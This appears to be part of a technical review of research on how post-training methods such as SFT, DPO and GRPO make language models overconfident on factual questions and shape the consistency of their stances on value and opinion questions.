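Huang and colleagues asked five base models and their post-trained versions 22,267 factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA, using greedy decoding. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if the model's confidence was at least 95%. For example, the post-trained Qwen3-8B gave Saskatoon as the capital of Saskatchewan with 98.7% confidence, although the capital is Regina. Each cell in the table gives the base model's figure first. The last column, calculated from the published counts, gives the accuracy of answers with at least 95% confidence.

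| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Confident errors | Confident answers that were right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3 → 41.6 | 0.097 → 0.378 | 97 → 1,366 | 96 → 75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9 → 37.9 | 0.042 → 0.400 | 50 → 1,768 | 97 → 74 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.3 → 45.6 | 0.018 → 0.262 | 38 → 596 | 97 → 89 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7 → 47.6 | 0.017 → 0.264 | 56 → 560 | 97 → 89 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0 → 43.4 | 0.066 → 0.371 | 104 → 2,061 | 96 → 77 |

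Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common, partly because the post-trained models gave far more high-confidence answers overall. LLaMA-3.1-8B, for example, gave 1,444 before post-training and 5,592 after. Calibration still clearly worsened after accounting for this increase (last column). A well-calibrated model would be right at least 95% of the time in this range. All five base models were, but the post-trained models were right only 74% to 89% of the time.

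Lower accuracy also raises ECE. If the post-trained LLaMA-3.1-8B was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 0.72. The base model's average confidence was about 0.55. Higher confidence would then account for roughly 0.16 of the rise in ECE, and lower accuracy for 0.10.

However, the paper's appendix gives conflicting figures for the same models and datasets. LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy rises with post-training, from 32.1% to 42.8% on PopQA and from 48.6% to 62.1% on TriviaQA, but its ECE still worsens, from 0.031 to 0.388 on PopQA and from 0.021 to 0.338 on TriviaQA. The counts of confident errors differ too. For base Mistral-7B, the paper gives 97 in one place and 63 in another. The direction of the change is the same everywhere, but the exact multiples are unreliable because their denominators are small and unstable.

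An answer can also reach the 95% threshold when its probability is below 95%, because Huang and colleagues define confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities, not the probability of the whole answer. Suppose a wrong name has three tokens with probabilities of 0.86, 1 and 1. The model would produce that name in 86% of samples, but its confidence is 0.86^(1/3) ≈ 0.95, so the name counts as a confident error.

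### How much of the change depends on the chat format?

To separate the effect of training from that of the chat template, Huang and colleagues retested three post-trained models with a plain "Q: … A:" prompt. The table shows the number of confident errors.

| Model | Base model | Post-trained, chat format | Post-trained, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
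| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

With the plain prompt, the post-trained models still made 4.1 to 13.7 times as many confident errors as the base models. Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the weights account for most of the overconfidence. But the plain prompt removed about half of the increase for Mistral, two-thirds for Qwen3 and 85% for LLaMA-3, so for two of the three models most of the increase appeared only in the chat format. Training is still the cause, because it taught the models to respond to that format, but much of the overconfidence depends on how the prompt is formatted. The two plain prompts also differed slightly, since the base models' prompt included an instruction and two worked examples.

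### Which stage does the harm?

Huang and colleagues also followed Tülu 3, an assistant built on LLaMA-3.1-8B, through its public checkpoints. First-token entropy in the table measures how widely the model spreads probability over the possible first tokens of an answer.

| Checkpoint | Confident errors | Confident answers that were right (%) | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 96 | 3.63 |
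| After SFT | 258 | 92 | 2.82 |
| After DPO | 621 | 88 | 2.15 |
| After RLVR | 852 | 87 | 1.94 |

Every stage added confident errors, and DPO added the most. Answers stayed about three tokens long throughout, so length cannot explain the trend.

Answer length does distort their other sequence, which runs from Mistral-7B through an SFT checkpoint to Zephyr, a DPO model. Confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. The SFT model answered in full sentences, in which ordinary words with many possible alternatives lowered the average token probability. With a threshold of 80% instead of 95%, the SFT model made slightly more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341). First-token entropy fell at both stages, from 3.15 to 1.98 and then to 0.70, but the first token of a long reply may be only "The", which carries little information about the answer.

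The Tülu results seem to contradict Zhu and colleagues, who found no further harm after instruction tuning. The amount of training may explain part of the difference. When Huang and colleagues ran DPO themselves on a post-trained Mistral-7B, using 3,000 preference pairs, one epoch raised the number of confident errors only from 1,615 to 1,641. After eight epochs the number was 2,409, and accuracy had fallen from about 47% to 44%. Preference training may do little extra damage to an already overconfident model if the run is short, but much more if it makes many passes over a small dataset.

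### When agreement stops being a warning sign

Confident errors tend to recur. When Huang and colleagues drew new samples at a temperature of 0.7, 68.4% of these errors came back for Mistral-7B and 72.3% for Qwen3-8B. At a temperature of 1.0, only 44.1% and 49.5% recurred, but when an error did not recur, the models mostly gave another wrong answer.

This undermines methods that use disagreement to detect errors. One such method, semantic entropy, measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a right answer above a wrong one, fell from 0.78 for the base models to 0.51 for the post-trained ones, about the same as guessing. A drop this large may not be typical. With a different measure of disagreement, Cox and colleagues found a much smaller gap between Llama 2 7B and its chat version, which they narrowed by sampling across paraphrases.

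Huang and colleagues resampled a single wording, so their results show whether answers are stable under random sampling, but not whether they are stable under changes of wording. A model that answers "Saskatoon" ten times out of ten to "What is the capital of Saskatchewan?" might still give the correct answer, "Regina", when asked which city is the seat of the province's government. Paraphrasing would then expose an error that resampling misses. If the model answered "Saskatoon" to both questions, neither method would reveal the error.

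The models' internal states still contain some information about which answers are right. Huang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the states of Mistral-7B to separate confident right answers from confident wrong ones. Near the last layer, the AUROC was 0.81 for the base model and 0.80 after ten epochs of DPO. Agreement between samples had an AUROC of only 0.54 among the post-trained model's confident answers, so much of the warning signal lost from its output was still present in its internal states.

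### Why preference training raises confidence

The objective of preference training itself explains why probabilities become so concentrated. RLHF looks for the distribution p that earns the highest average reward r while staying close to a reference model, usually the SFT checkpoint:

maximise Σ p(y) r(y) − β × Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / p_ref(y) )

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference model, and β sets how strongly training penalises it. To find the maximum, take the derivative for each answer y and set it to zero, with a constant λ to keep the probabilities adding up to 1:

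r(y) − β ln( p(y) / p_ref(y) ) − β − λ = 0

Solving for p(y) gives

p(y) ∝ p_ref(y) × exp( r(y) / β )

DPO has the same optimum.

The reward comes from human choices. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the log-odds of raters preferring answer A to answer B equal the difference between the two rewards. If a share s of raters prefers A, then r(A) − r(B) = ln( s / (1 − s) ). Substituting this gives

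p(A) / p(B) = ( p_ref(A) / p_ref(B) ) × ( s / (1 − s) )^(1/β)

Suppose the reference model gives A and B equal probability, 60% of raters prefer A, and the KL penalty weight β is 0.1. The trained model's odds of choosing A over B are then (0.6/0.4)¹⁰ = 57.7, so it chooses A about 98% of the time. With β at 1, it would choose A 60% of the time, as the raters do. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves an equivalent result and reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. In its example, an 80 to 20 split with β at 0.1 gives the majority answer a probability of 99.9999%.

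Whether this counts as sharpening or as a common shift depends on how the reward varies with wording. In log-odds, the formula says

new log-odds = old log-odds + (1/β) × ln( s / (1 − s) )

If the raters' split is the same for every wording, training adds the same amount to each wording's log-odds, which is a common shift. In the earlier example about compulsory voting, the five wordings had log-odds from −0.2 to 0.8. A 60 to 40 split in favour of "yes" would add 4.05 to all of them and raise every probability of "yes" to about 98% or 99%. Top-answer agreement would become perfect even though the raters split only 60 to 40. If the reward for each wording instead reflected the model's own probabilities, so that s equalled the old probability of "yes", training would multiply every log-odds value by 1 + 1/β, or 11. This is pure sharpening, and it would make "no" even more likely for the one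 wording where it was already the more likely answer. Real training could produce any mixture of the two.

The calculation assumes that raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the reward captures their split exactly, that the model can represent any distribution, and that training reaches the optimum. In practice, training stops well before that. But many preference datasets contain only one judgement per pair, so the data look unanimous even if other raters would have disagreed. DPO then has no finite optimum for the pair. Huang and colleagues point out that the training signal keeps pushing the two responses apart however large the gap is.

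Their experiments with β found an effect in the direction the theory predicts, but a much smaller one. After one epoch of DPO on Mistral-7B, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.1 to 0.05 raised the number of confident errors from 1,595 to 1,630 to 1,701, and ECE from 0.370 to 0.377 to 0.389.

The derivation also covers only answers that the reward distinguishes. For a model to become overconfident about the capital of Saskatchewan, its habit of favouring one response must spread to questions outside the preference data. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that it does, and that a model that has learned to favour one of two responses almost exclusively does the same with the options of a multiple-choice question, whether or not the favoured option is right.

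### Calibration over meanings

Token probabilities can understate a model's confidence in an answer that it could phrase in several ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) therefore measures calibration over meanings, grouping answers that mean the same thing. It tests base and post-trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on four question sets. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated by this measure, even those with 1 billion parameters or fewer, and whether they answered in a word or a sentence made little difference. The paper's explanation is that calibration over meanings depends on whether the model can predict the distribution of its answers before it starts to write.

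Post-training could break this calibration, which makes it harder to attribute the overconfidence to answer style alone. Written reasoning could also break it. Base models became underconfident on mathematics when they reasoned before answering, whereas models are usually overconfident after post-training.

Confidence scores can get better at ranking answers even where calibration worsens. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tests how SFT changes six confidence scores on translation, reading comprehension and school mathematics. It uses the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much a user gains by discarding the least confident answers instead of random ones, with 0 meaning no gain. For average token probability, the ratio rose from 0.09 to 0.37 on translation and from 0.06 to 0.35 on reading comprehension, but hardly changed on mathematics. For another score, it fell from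 0.09 to −0.24 on the same reading task. A claim that SFT helps or harms confidence scores therefore needs to name the score and the task.

### Before, during and after written reasoning

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards can also make models overconfident. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems. Accuracy and confidence both increased, and a measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

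In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems, each with a different method. SFT used correct solutions from a larger model. Reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward for the right final answer. In on-policy distillation, the model wrote its own solutions and learned to match the larger model's token probabilities on them. They measured confidence by how sharply the next-token distribution peaked.

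One test checked whether the model's confidence in its first token, before any reasoning, predicted which problems it would solve. A second test, after reasoning, compared a majority vote over all sampled solutions with a vote over the most confident 10%. The figures are averages over four benchmarks.

| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Majority vote (%) | Vote of most confident 10% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
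| None (starting assistant) | 0.594 | 46.2 | 46.4 |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8 | 54.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4 | 62.8 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5 | 53.5 |

With reinforcement learning, the model's confidence was the worst predictor of correctness before reasoning and the best afterwards. Its AUROC before reasoning was 0.320, which is below chance, so the model tended to be more confident on problems it would fail. Once it had committed to an approach, its confidence clearly separated right solutions from wrong ones. With distillation, early confidence was useful, but towards the end the model became more confident in wrong solutions than in right ones.

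SFT showed its clearest advantage when Li and colleagues stopped solutions mid-reasoning if confidence dropped. Cutting the token budget to 30% raised the SFT model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 18.8% to 26.9%. The model trained with reinforcement learning peaked at 25.1% with half the budget and fell to 22.9% at 30%.

Some of these benchmarks are very small, but the results before and after reasoning go in the same direction on MATH500 alone, which has 500 problems. All the results come from one 7-billion-parameter model and one subject. They also measure ranking, so they do not contradict the finding that GRPO raises overconfidence.

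### Repairing calibration

The simplest way to correct a model's calibration is to fit one temperature on held-out questions. Xiao and colleagues compared this with further fine-tuning on four models that were overconfident after preference training. They fine-tuned each model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with their correct answers, then tested it on 2,000 questions from the same sources and 2,000 from ARC-Challenge, which they had not used for training. The table gives ECE.

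| Model | Same sources: original | Temperature | Fine-tuning | ARC-Challenge: original | Temperature | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

Fine-tuning improved calibration more than a single temperature did on questions like those it trained on, and it raised accuracy there by 1 to 4 percentage points. On ARC-Challenge, a single temperature did as well or better for two of the four models. Judges rated the models' open-ended responses about as highly after fine-tuning as before, so it did not undo the preference training.

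Although the method is called calibration-aware fine-tuning, Xiao and colleagues found that adding an explicit penalty for miscalibration made little difference to these results. Ordinary SFT on relevant questions was enough to repair calibration. This qualifies the finding that instruction tuning harms calibration, since the content of the training examples evidently matters. The penalty did help in a second version of the method, which also trained on the text of the questions. That version raised accuracy on similar questions to between 60% and 85%, but left ECE between 0.05 and 0.10.

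Scaling with a single temperature removed 42% to 60% of the ECE on questions from the same sources, so uniform sharpening can account for about half of the miscalibration there. The rest must have another cause, such as overconfidence that is stronger on some questions than on others. Xiao and colleagues chose these four models because their calibration was poor, so the figures may not be typical. The official Llama 3.1 8B release was fairly well calibrated in their tests.

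Other repairs change the preference training itself. Huang and colleagues capped the gap that DPO can create between the chosen and rejected response, and lowered the cap where the reference model was uncertain. Once a pair reaches the cap, it no longer affects the weights. Compared with standard DPO, this reduced confident errors by 2.4% after one epoch and by 35.3% after eight, from 2,409 to 1,559. Accuracy after eight epochs stayed at 47.6% instead of falling to 43.8%. But the model had made 1,615 confident errors before DPO began, so the cap mainly prevented an increase. ECE still rose over ten epochs, from 0.279 to 0.363, compared with 0.282 to 0.410 under standard DPO.

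The ceiling also made agreement more informative. Among confident answers, agreement between five samples had an AUROC of 0.508 after standard DPO and 0.658 with the ceiling.

Slocum and colleagues split the penalty in the RLHF objective into two parts. One keeps responses likely under the reference model, and the other rewards variety and has its own weight, α. Raters' preferences then enter the optimum with an exponent of 1/α instead of 1/β, so a developer can keep the trained model close to the reference model without turning a 60 to 40 split among raters into near-certainty. They report better calibration on multiple-choice tests, although quality declined when they set α too high.

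*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) trains agreement directly. During GRPO, it rewards the model for correct answers and for agreement in meaning among its samples that matches their correctness. Agreement should then be high for right answers and low for wrong ones.

### Reading consistency and calibration together

A rise in agreement alongside worse calibration suggests sharpening. As in the voting example, uniform sharpening usually raises agreement between samples but leaves top-answer agreement unchanged. If top-answer agreement rises too, training has also changed some top answers. The table shows the patterns to expect on factual questions when the earlier checkpoint is well calibrated.

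| Change | Agreement between samples | Top-answer agreement | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sharpening | usually rises | unchanged | unchanged | rises | about the same |
| Better knowledge | rises | rises | rises | may go either way | may go either way |
| Common shift towards wrong answers | rises | rises | falls | rises | often falls |

Accuracy here means how often the most probable answer is correct. Real checkpoints usually combine several of these changes, so the table is a guide to what to test next.

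A researcher can test whether sharpening explains a gain in agreement by setting the later checkpoint's temperature so that its average confidence matches the earlier level, then measuring agreement between samples again. In the voting example, a temperature of 5 returns the sharpened model exactly to its original probabilities, which removes the entire gain. Any gain that remains after this adjustment needs another explanation, such as better knowledge or a common shift.

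Unlike ECE and AUROC, the test does not require an answer key, so it also works for questions about values and politics. If a model becomes 98% confident that voting should be compulsory, no measure of calibration can show whether that confidence is too high.

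## Do answers about values and opinions become steadier after preference training?

There is no clear evidence that answers about values and opinions become steadier after preference training. In comparisons with base models, finished assistants were mostly less consistent, although the measure gives higher scores to models with no strong view. Studies that follow models through training suggest that SFT sets most of their stances and that ordinary preference data have a weaker effect. Preference data with sharply opposed answers can change stances substantially, but a model trained on numbered options may learn to choose a particular number rather than express a particular view.

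### Base models and assistants on controversial topics

In 2024, Moore and colleagues tested whether language models are consistent enough to be said to have "values". They used GPT-4 to write about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, from euthanasia to Thanksgiving, counting every paraphrase and translation. Without translations, there are 3,793 questions on 180 topics. Models answered in English, Chinese, German or Japanese, either by choosing an option or by writing arguments. Another model then classified the stance of those arguments. The score is the Jensen-Shannon distance from a common centre, with a maximum of 0.46 for two options.

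The study scored consistency across different questions on the same topic separately from consistency across paraphrases of one question. These are the topic scores for Llama 3 70B and 84 people, on US topics in English. Higher scores mean less consistency.

| | Average | Most consistent topic | Least consistent topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Assistant | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
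| People | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |

The assistant scored 0 on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia, while the base model scored about 0.1 and 0.2. Like the people, the assistant was steady on some topics and wavered on others. It was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones.

The choice of questions may explain part of this contrast. "Yes" means support in all four questions about women's rights. On euthanasia, "yes" means support in three questions and opposition in two, so a model that always said "yes" would score 0 on women's rights and about 0.45 on euthanasia. The score also treats it as a contradiction to believe both that euthanasia should be legal and that it could be misused, though a person could reasonably believe both. Moore and colleagues found a bias towards "yes", but overall consistency changed little when they kept only the questions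 where "yes" means support.

On paraphrases, the assistants were again less consistent than their base models, with the possible exception of Llama 3. The paper's text describes the Llama 3 assistant as about 33% less consistent than its base model, but a figure caption names it as the exception. The caption is probably right, because the same sentence in the text contrasts the Llama 3 assistant with "all other chat models". The English paraphrases are the most reliable, since the researchers read them all and removed only three of 657 on controversial topics. For the other languages, annotators judged 69% of the paraphrase sets equivalent.

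The distance measure may explain why base models did so well. Suppose a model favours support on half of a topic's questions and opposition on the other half. If it gives its favoured stance a probability of 67% each time, it scores 0.12, the same as the average for base Llama 3. Raising that probability to 95% raises the score to 0.38, although the model's top answers stay the same.

This explanation is an inference, because Moore and colleagues did not report how evenly the base models spread their probabilities, but the range of scores supports it. Base Llama 3 scored between 0.07 and 0.20 on every topic, as a model without strong leanings would. The assistant's highest score, 0.45, is possible only if it gave contradictory answers with near certainty. People's scores are not directly comparable with either model's, because people answered only "yes" or "no", so a slight change of mind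 counted as a complete reversal.

The prompts also differed, because the base models needed a worked example, a question whose answer was "yes". The assistants were finished releases, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of preference training from that of SFT.

### Stances during SFT and preference training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked stances through both stages. They selected 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", from prompts that people in 75 countries had written for chatbots. At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral. The researchers averaged these estimates over a topic's 50 questions to get the model's stance on it. In a check of 100 answers, two of the researchers agreed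 with GPT-4o 92% of the time.

One study trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on one of two supervised fine-tuning datasets: WildChat, which contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, which contains machine-written instructions and answers. Training on WildChat raised the probability that Llama 3 3B would answer neutrally about immigration by 0.38, and most of the change came in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15.

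Neither dataset was meant to teach opinions, but the models' stances moved towards those in the data. Among the examples relevant to the test topics, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. In a sample of 500 of WildChat's neutral examples, 62% were refusals and 38% gave a balanced discussion.

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models on two widely used preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They compared DPO with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method common in RLHF) and SimPO (a variant of DPO that needs no reference model). The table shows how the probability of each stance changed with training on UltraFeedback.

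| Topic | Stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| | Neutral | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | Support | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| | Neutral | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| | Oppose | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.01 |
| Climate action | Support | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| | Neutral | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| | Oppose | −0.01 | +0.10 | −0.03 |

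They describe these changes as minimal, which understates them. Most are much smaller than the 0.38 change from SFT on WildChat, but SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27, more than SFT on Alpaca raised support for immigration. Neutrality also fell in all nine cases.

The proposed reason for the weak effect is that the preferred and rejected responses usually expressed similar values and differed mainly in length, tone and style. The formula for the optimum of preference training implies the same result. If the judgements are unrelated to stance, they split evenly between the two sides, and the log-odds between them do not shift.

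### When the preferred answers take sides

To widen the gap, Bhatia and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B write two responses to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They always labeled the supporting response as preferred in one set of training runs and the opposing response as preferred in another.

When the preferred responses supported immigration, DPO raised Llama 3 3B's probability of supporting it by 0.53, while SimPO raised it by 0.15. When the preferred responses opposed immigration, DPO shifted the model toward opposition, but opposition did not become its main stance. PPO hardly changed the model's stance in either direction, although a lower penalty for moving away from the SFT model allowed larger shifts.

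The two DPO results could differ without any resistance to opposing views, because the same change in log-odds has a smaller effect on the probability of a stance that starts out unlikely. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but one of 10% only to 45%.

The ranking of the methods is less certain. DPO's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO. The learning rates followed recommendations from earlier work, but they could explain some of the difference between the methods.

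None of this shows whether the answers became steadier, because each question had only one wording and the score is an average over a whole topic. An average of 50% support could come from evenly split answers to every question, or from consistent support on half the questions and consistent opposition on the rest.

### Eleven mixtures of two groups' opinions

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled the opinions in the training data more closely and included rewordings. They used multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys, and kept those on which two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. This left 200 questions that divided Democrats from Republicans, 156 that divided people by education, and 104 that divided evangelical Protestants from everyone else. They used half of each set for training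 and the other half to test whether the effects spread to new questions.

GPT-5.6-Sol produced 25 rewordings of each training question, five of them paraphrases and 20 made by replacing words with synonyms. The models were trained only on the rewordings and tested on the original wording. There were eleven versions of the training data, in which the share of examples with the first group's answer ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The remaining examples had the second group's answer.

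Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo 2 7B, all starting as base models, followed five training paths:

- SFT
- SFT, then DPO
- SFT, then GRPO
- SFT, then DPO, then GRPO
- SFT, then GRPO, then DPO

Only the last stage of each path used the mixture under test. Any earlier stages used an even mixture, so that the model entered the last stage with little preference for either group.

Every path began with SFT because the base models could not do the task. They chose the first option for at least 94.9% of the questions in every set, so Liu and colleagues did not treat their answers as preferences. A standard paraphrase test would not detect this problem if the options stayed in the same order, because a model that always chose the first one would have perfect top-answer agreement without any opinion.

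The agreement score is the share of matching answers that belong to the first group:

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ count the questions on which the model's top answer matches each group's most common answer. Amplification is how much further the score lies from 50% than the training mixture does. For example, if 70% of the training answers are Democratic and the model agrees with Democrats on 90% of questions, amplification is 20 points. The table averages the published scores over the three models and three pairs of groups. The highest possible average is 25 points.

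| Training path | Questions covered in training | Questions absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On questions covered in training, the models usually overrepresented the majority in the data. On new questions, they still moved towards the majority group, but by less than its share of the training data would predict, and the effect levelled off once one group supplied more than about 70% of the answers.

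Some of the amplification comes from counting only top answers. Suppose a model matched a 60% mixture perfectly by giving the Democratic answer with 60% probability on every question. The Democratic answer would always be its top answer, so agreement would be 100% and amplification 40 points. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead, amplification persisted but was smaller for all five paths. The drop was largest for SFT, which left the models least confident. Training the models to write out their reasoning before they answered also brought agreement close to the mixture.

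### Firm answers from balanced data

The even mixture shows most clearly what DPO adds. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average confidence was below 0.25 after SFT on balanced data, about 0.7 after subsequent DPO on balanced data, and over 0.9 after a further stage of GRPO. On a question with two options, these values correspond to probabilities of about 79%, 95% and 99% for the top answer. The models still agreed roughly equally with the two groups, so they had not adopted either group's views overall, but their answers to individual questions had become much firmer.

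These firm answers could have arisen by chance. If the two groups' answers were distributed at random, a typical question would have about 15 rewordings with one answer and 10 with the other. Liu and colleagues used a β of 0.1, which is low enough that the optimum of DPO would turn such a split into near-certainty about the more common answer. They did not test this explanation, but a preference that arose this way could be very consistent across paraphrases and still reflect only a random imbalance in the training examples.

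High confidence may also explain why GRPO had so little effect after DPO, since GRPO learns nothing from a group of identical answers.

### How easily later changes reverse the answers

A second round of SFT could remove an existing preference completely. From any starting point, a new mixture of 40% to 60% returned the model to equal agreement with Democrats and Republicans. DPO on balanced data left the model close to where it began, and offsetting a strong preference required a clear majority of opposing answers. When training included both DPO and GRPO, some models did not return to equal agreement under any mixture.

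Liu and colleagues also tried to reverse the answers of 297 versions of Llama 3.1 8B with five interventions. Two changed the prompt, one by attributing the opposing answer to a group such as most people or researchers (endorsement), and the other by telling the model to ignore the question and give the opposing answer's number (override). A third, steering, added a vector to the model's activations. The last two changed the weights, one by removing half of the final stage's update and the other by training on 40 examples with opposing answers.

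The flip rate is the share of answers matching the model's favoured group that switched to the opposing group's answer. The table gives average flip rates, in percent, for models with two training stages.

| Preference after first stage → after last stage | Endorsement | Override | Steering | Half of update removed | 40 opposing examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral → neutral | 21 | 58 | 30 | 7 | 27 |
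| Neutral → Democratic | 9 | 39 | 30 | 13 | 29 |
| Neutral → Republican | 2 | 10 | 16 | 11 | 36 |
| Democratic → Democratic | 2 | 14 | 8 | 1 | 26 |
| Republican → Republican | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 20 |
| Democratic → Republican | 2 | 6 | 23 | 48 | 35 |
| Republican → Democratic | 1 | 2 | 5 | 59 | 37 |

Models that had a clear preference after the first stage rarely changed their answers in response to the prompts, even when the last stage had reversed that preference. But removing half of the last update undid many of these reversals. A model's answers can therefore stay the same when the prompt changes, even though a modest change to its weights would restore the answers it gave before the last stage.

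Reversals produced by DPO were more fragile than those produced by a second round of SFT. Among models that had switched from Republican to Democratic answers, removing half of the update flipped 94% of answers after DPO and 38% after SFT. Among models that had switched the other way, the figures were 59% and 39%. Each group has only three or four DPO models, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

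A low flip rate under the override prompt is also ambiguous. These models had trained only on survey questions, so some may have kept their answers because they had never learned to follow such an instruction.

### Reversing the order of the options

Liu and colleagues used a different test to find out whether these models had learned views or only option numbers. They reversed the order of the options but kept the numbers in ascending order. Suppose a question offers "1. A major problem" and "2. Not a problem", and the training answers favour the first. After the reversal, a model that had learned the view should choose 2, while one that had learned only the number would still choose 1, which is now "Not a problem".

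In most cases, reversing the order also reversed the measured preference. More Democratic answers in the training data led to more Democratic choices with the original order, but to fewer with the reversed order. Rewording the instructions had much less effect. Asking which statement was closer to the model's own view, or adding that there was no right answer, gave results similar to the original prompt. A test that varied only the wording would have made the preferences look stable.

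The training data encouraged this. All 25 rewordings of a question listed its options in the same order, so each group's answer kept the same number while the wording changed, which made the number a simple and reliable cue.

Replacing the numbers with letters, without changing the order, also weakened the preferences. Across the eleven mixtures, the range of agreement scores shrank by 0.04 to 0.19 after SFT alone, but by 0.31 to 0.60 on the other paths reported. On those paths, SFT had used balanced data, so the preference came from DPO or GRPO. The preferences learned in those stages seem to have depended more on the digits themselves. The SFT preferences mostly remained after the change to letters but usually reversed when the order of the options was reversed, which suggests that they depended more on position.

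The habit also affected questions that had nothing to do with opinions. WinoGrande is a set of commonsense puzzles with two numbered options. The correct answer was "1" for 51% of the puzzles, but models answered "1" on anywhere from 13% to 95% of them, depending on their opinion training. On MMLU, which labels its options with letters, opinion training changed the models' choices much less.

Some evidence suggests an effect beyond numbered labels. Smaller "student" models trained on these models' answers to MMLU or school mathematics problems moved slightly towards the opinions of the model that supplied the answers. On covered questions, students of opposed teachers differed by an average of only 1.5 to 5.6 points, compared with 62.8 points between the teachers themselves. The final test also used numbered opinion questions, so a hidden tendency towards certain numbers could still explain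 part of the students' shift.

Preferences learned through numbered answers therefore need to be tested with the options in a different order. Shuffling the options separately for each rewording during training would do more, because neither view would then be tied to a particular number. Three ordinary instruction-tuned models also changed about half of their answers when the options were reversed, so the problem is not limited to models trained on opinions.

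### Preference training compared with SFT

Both sets of training experiments suggest that SFT does more than preference training to set a model's stances. But Liu and colleagues used a learning rate 40 times as high for SFT as for DPO and GRPO, so SFT may have reshaped opinions more easily because it changed the weights more. The DPO runs of Bhatia and colleagues are more informative. They used half the SFT learning rate, and under the same settings, ordinary preference data produced small shifts while opposed responses produced a large one, which supports the explanation that the content of the data matters.

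Neither study measured how often a model gave the same answer to different paraphrases of a question before and after preference training. Liu and colleagues came closest by testing models on the original wordings and some of the rewordings used in training. The overall agreement scores were similar, but averages can hide changes on individual questions.

These experiments also differ from commercial post-training. Liu and colleagues trained models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on at most 2,500 opinion examples, with answers chosen from numbered lists. Amplification persisted after SFT when they added five MMLU questions for every opinion example, but opinions still made up a far larger share of the data than they are likely to in a general-purpose dataset. Commercial preference data also consist largely of free-form responses, which give a model less chance to learn option numbers.

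UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF are closer to ordinary practice, but the preference data behind the largest commercial assistants are not public. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post by Josh Engels and others, "SFT drives Gemini's safety properties", as a sign that the pattern extends to a commercial model and beyond values. Political stances could still be different, because a developer that consistently rewarded neutral answers over partisan ones would create a clear gap in values between preferred and rejected responses. Neither study tested such a gap.

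## How can a stable preference be told from sensitivity to wording?

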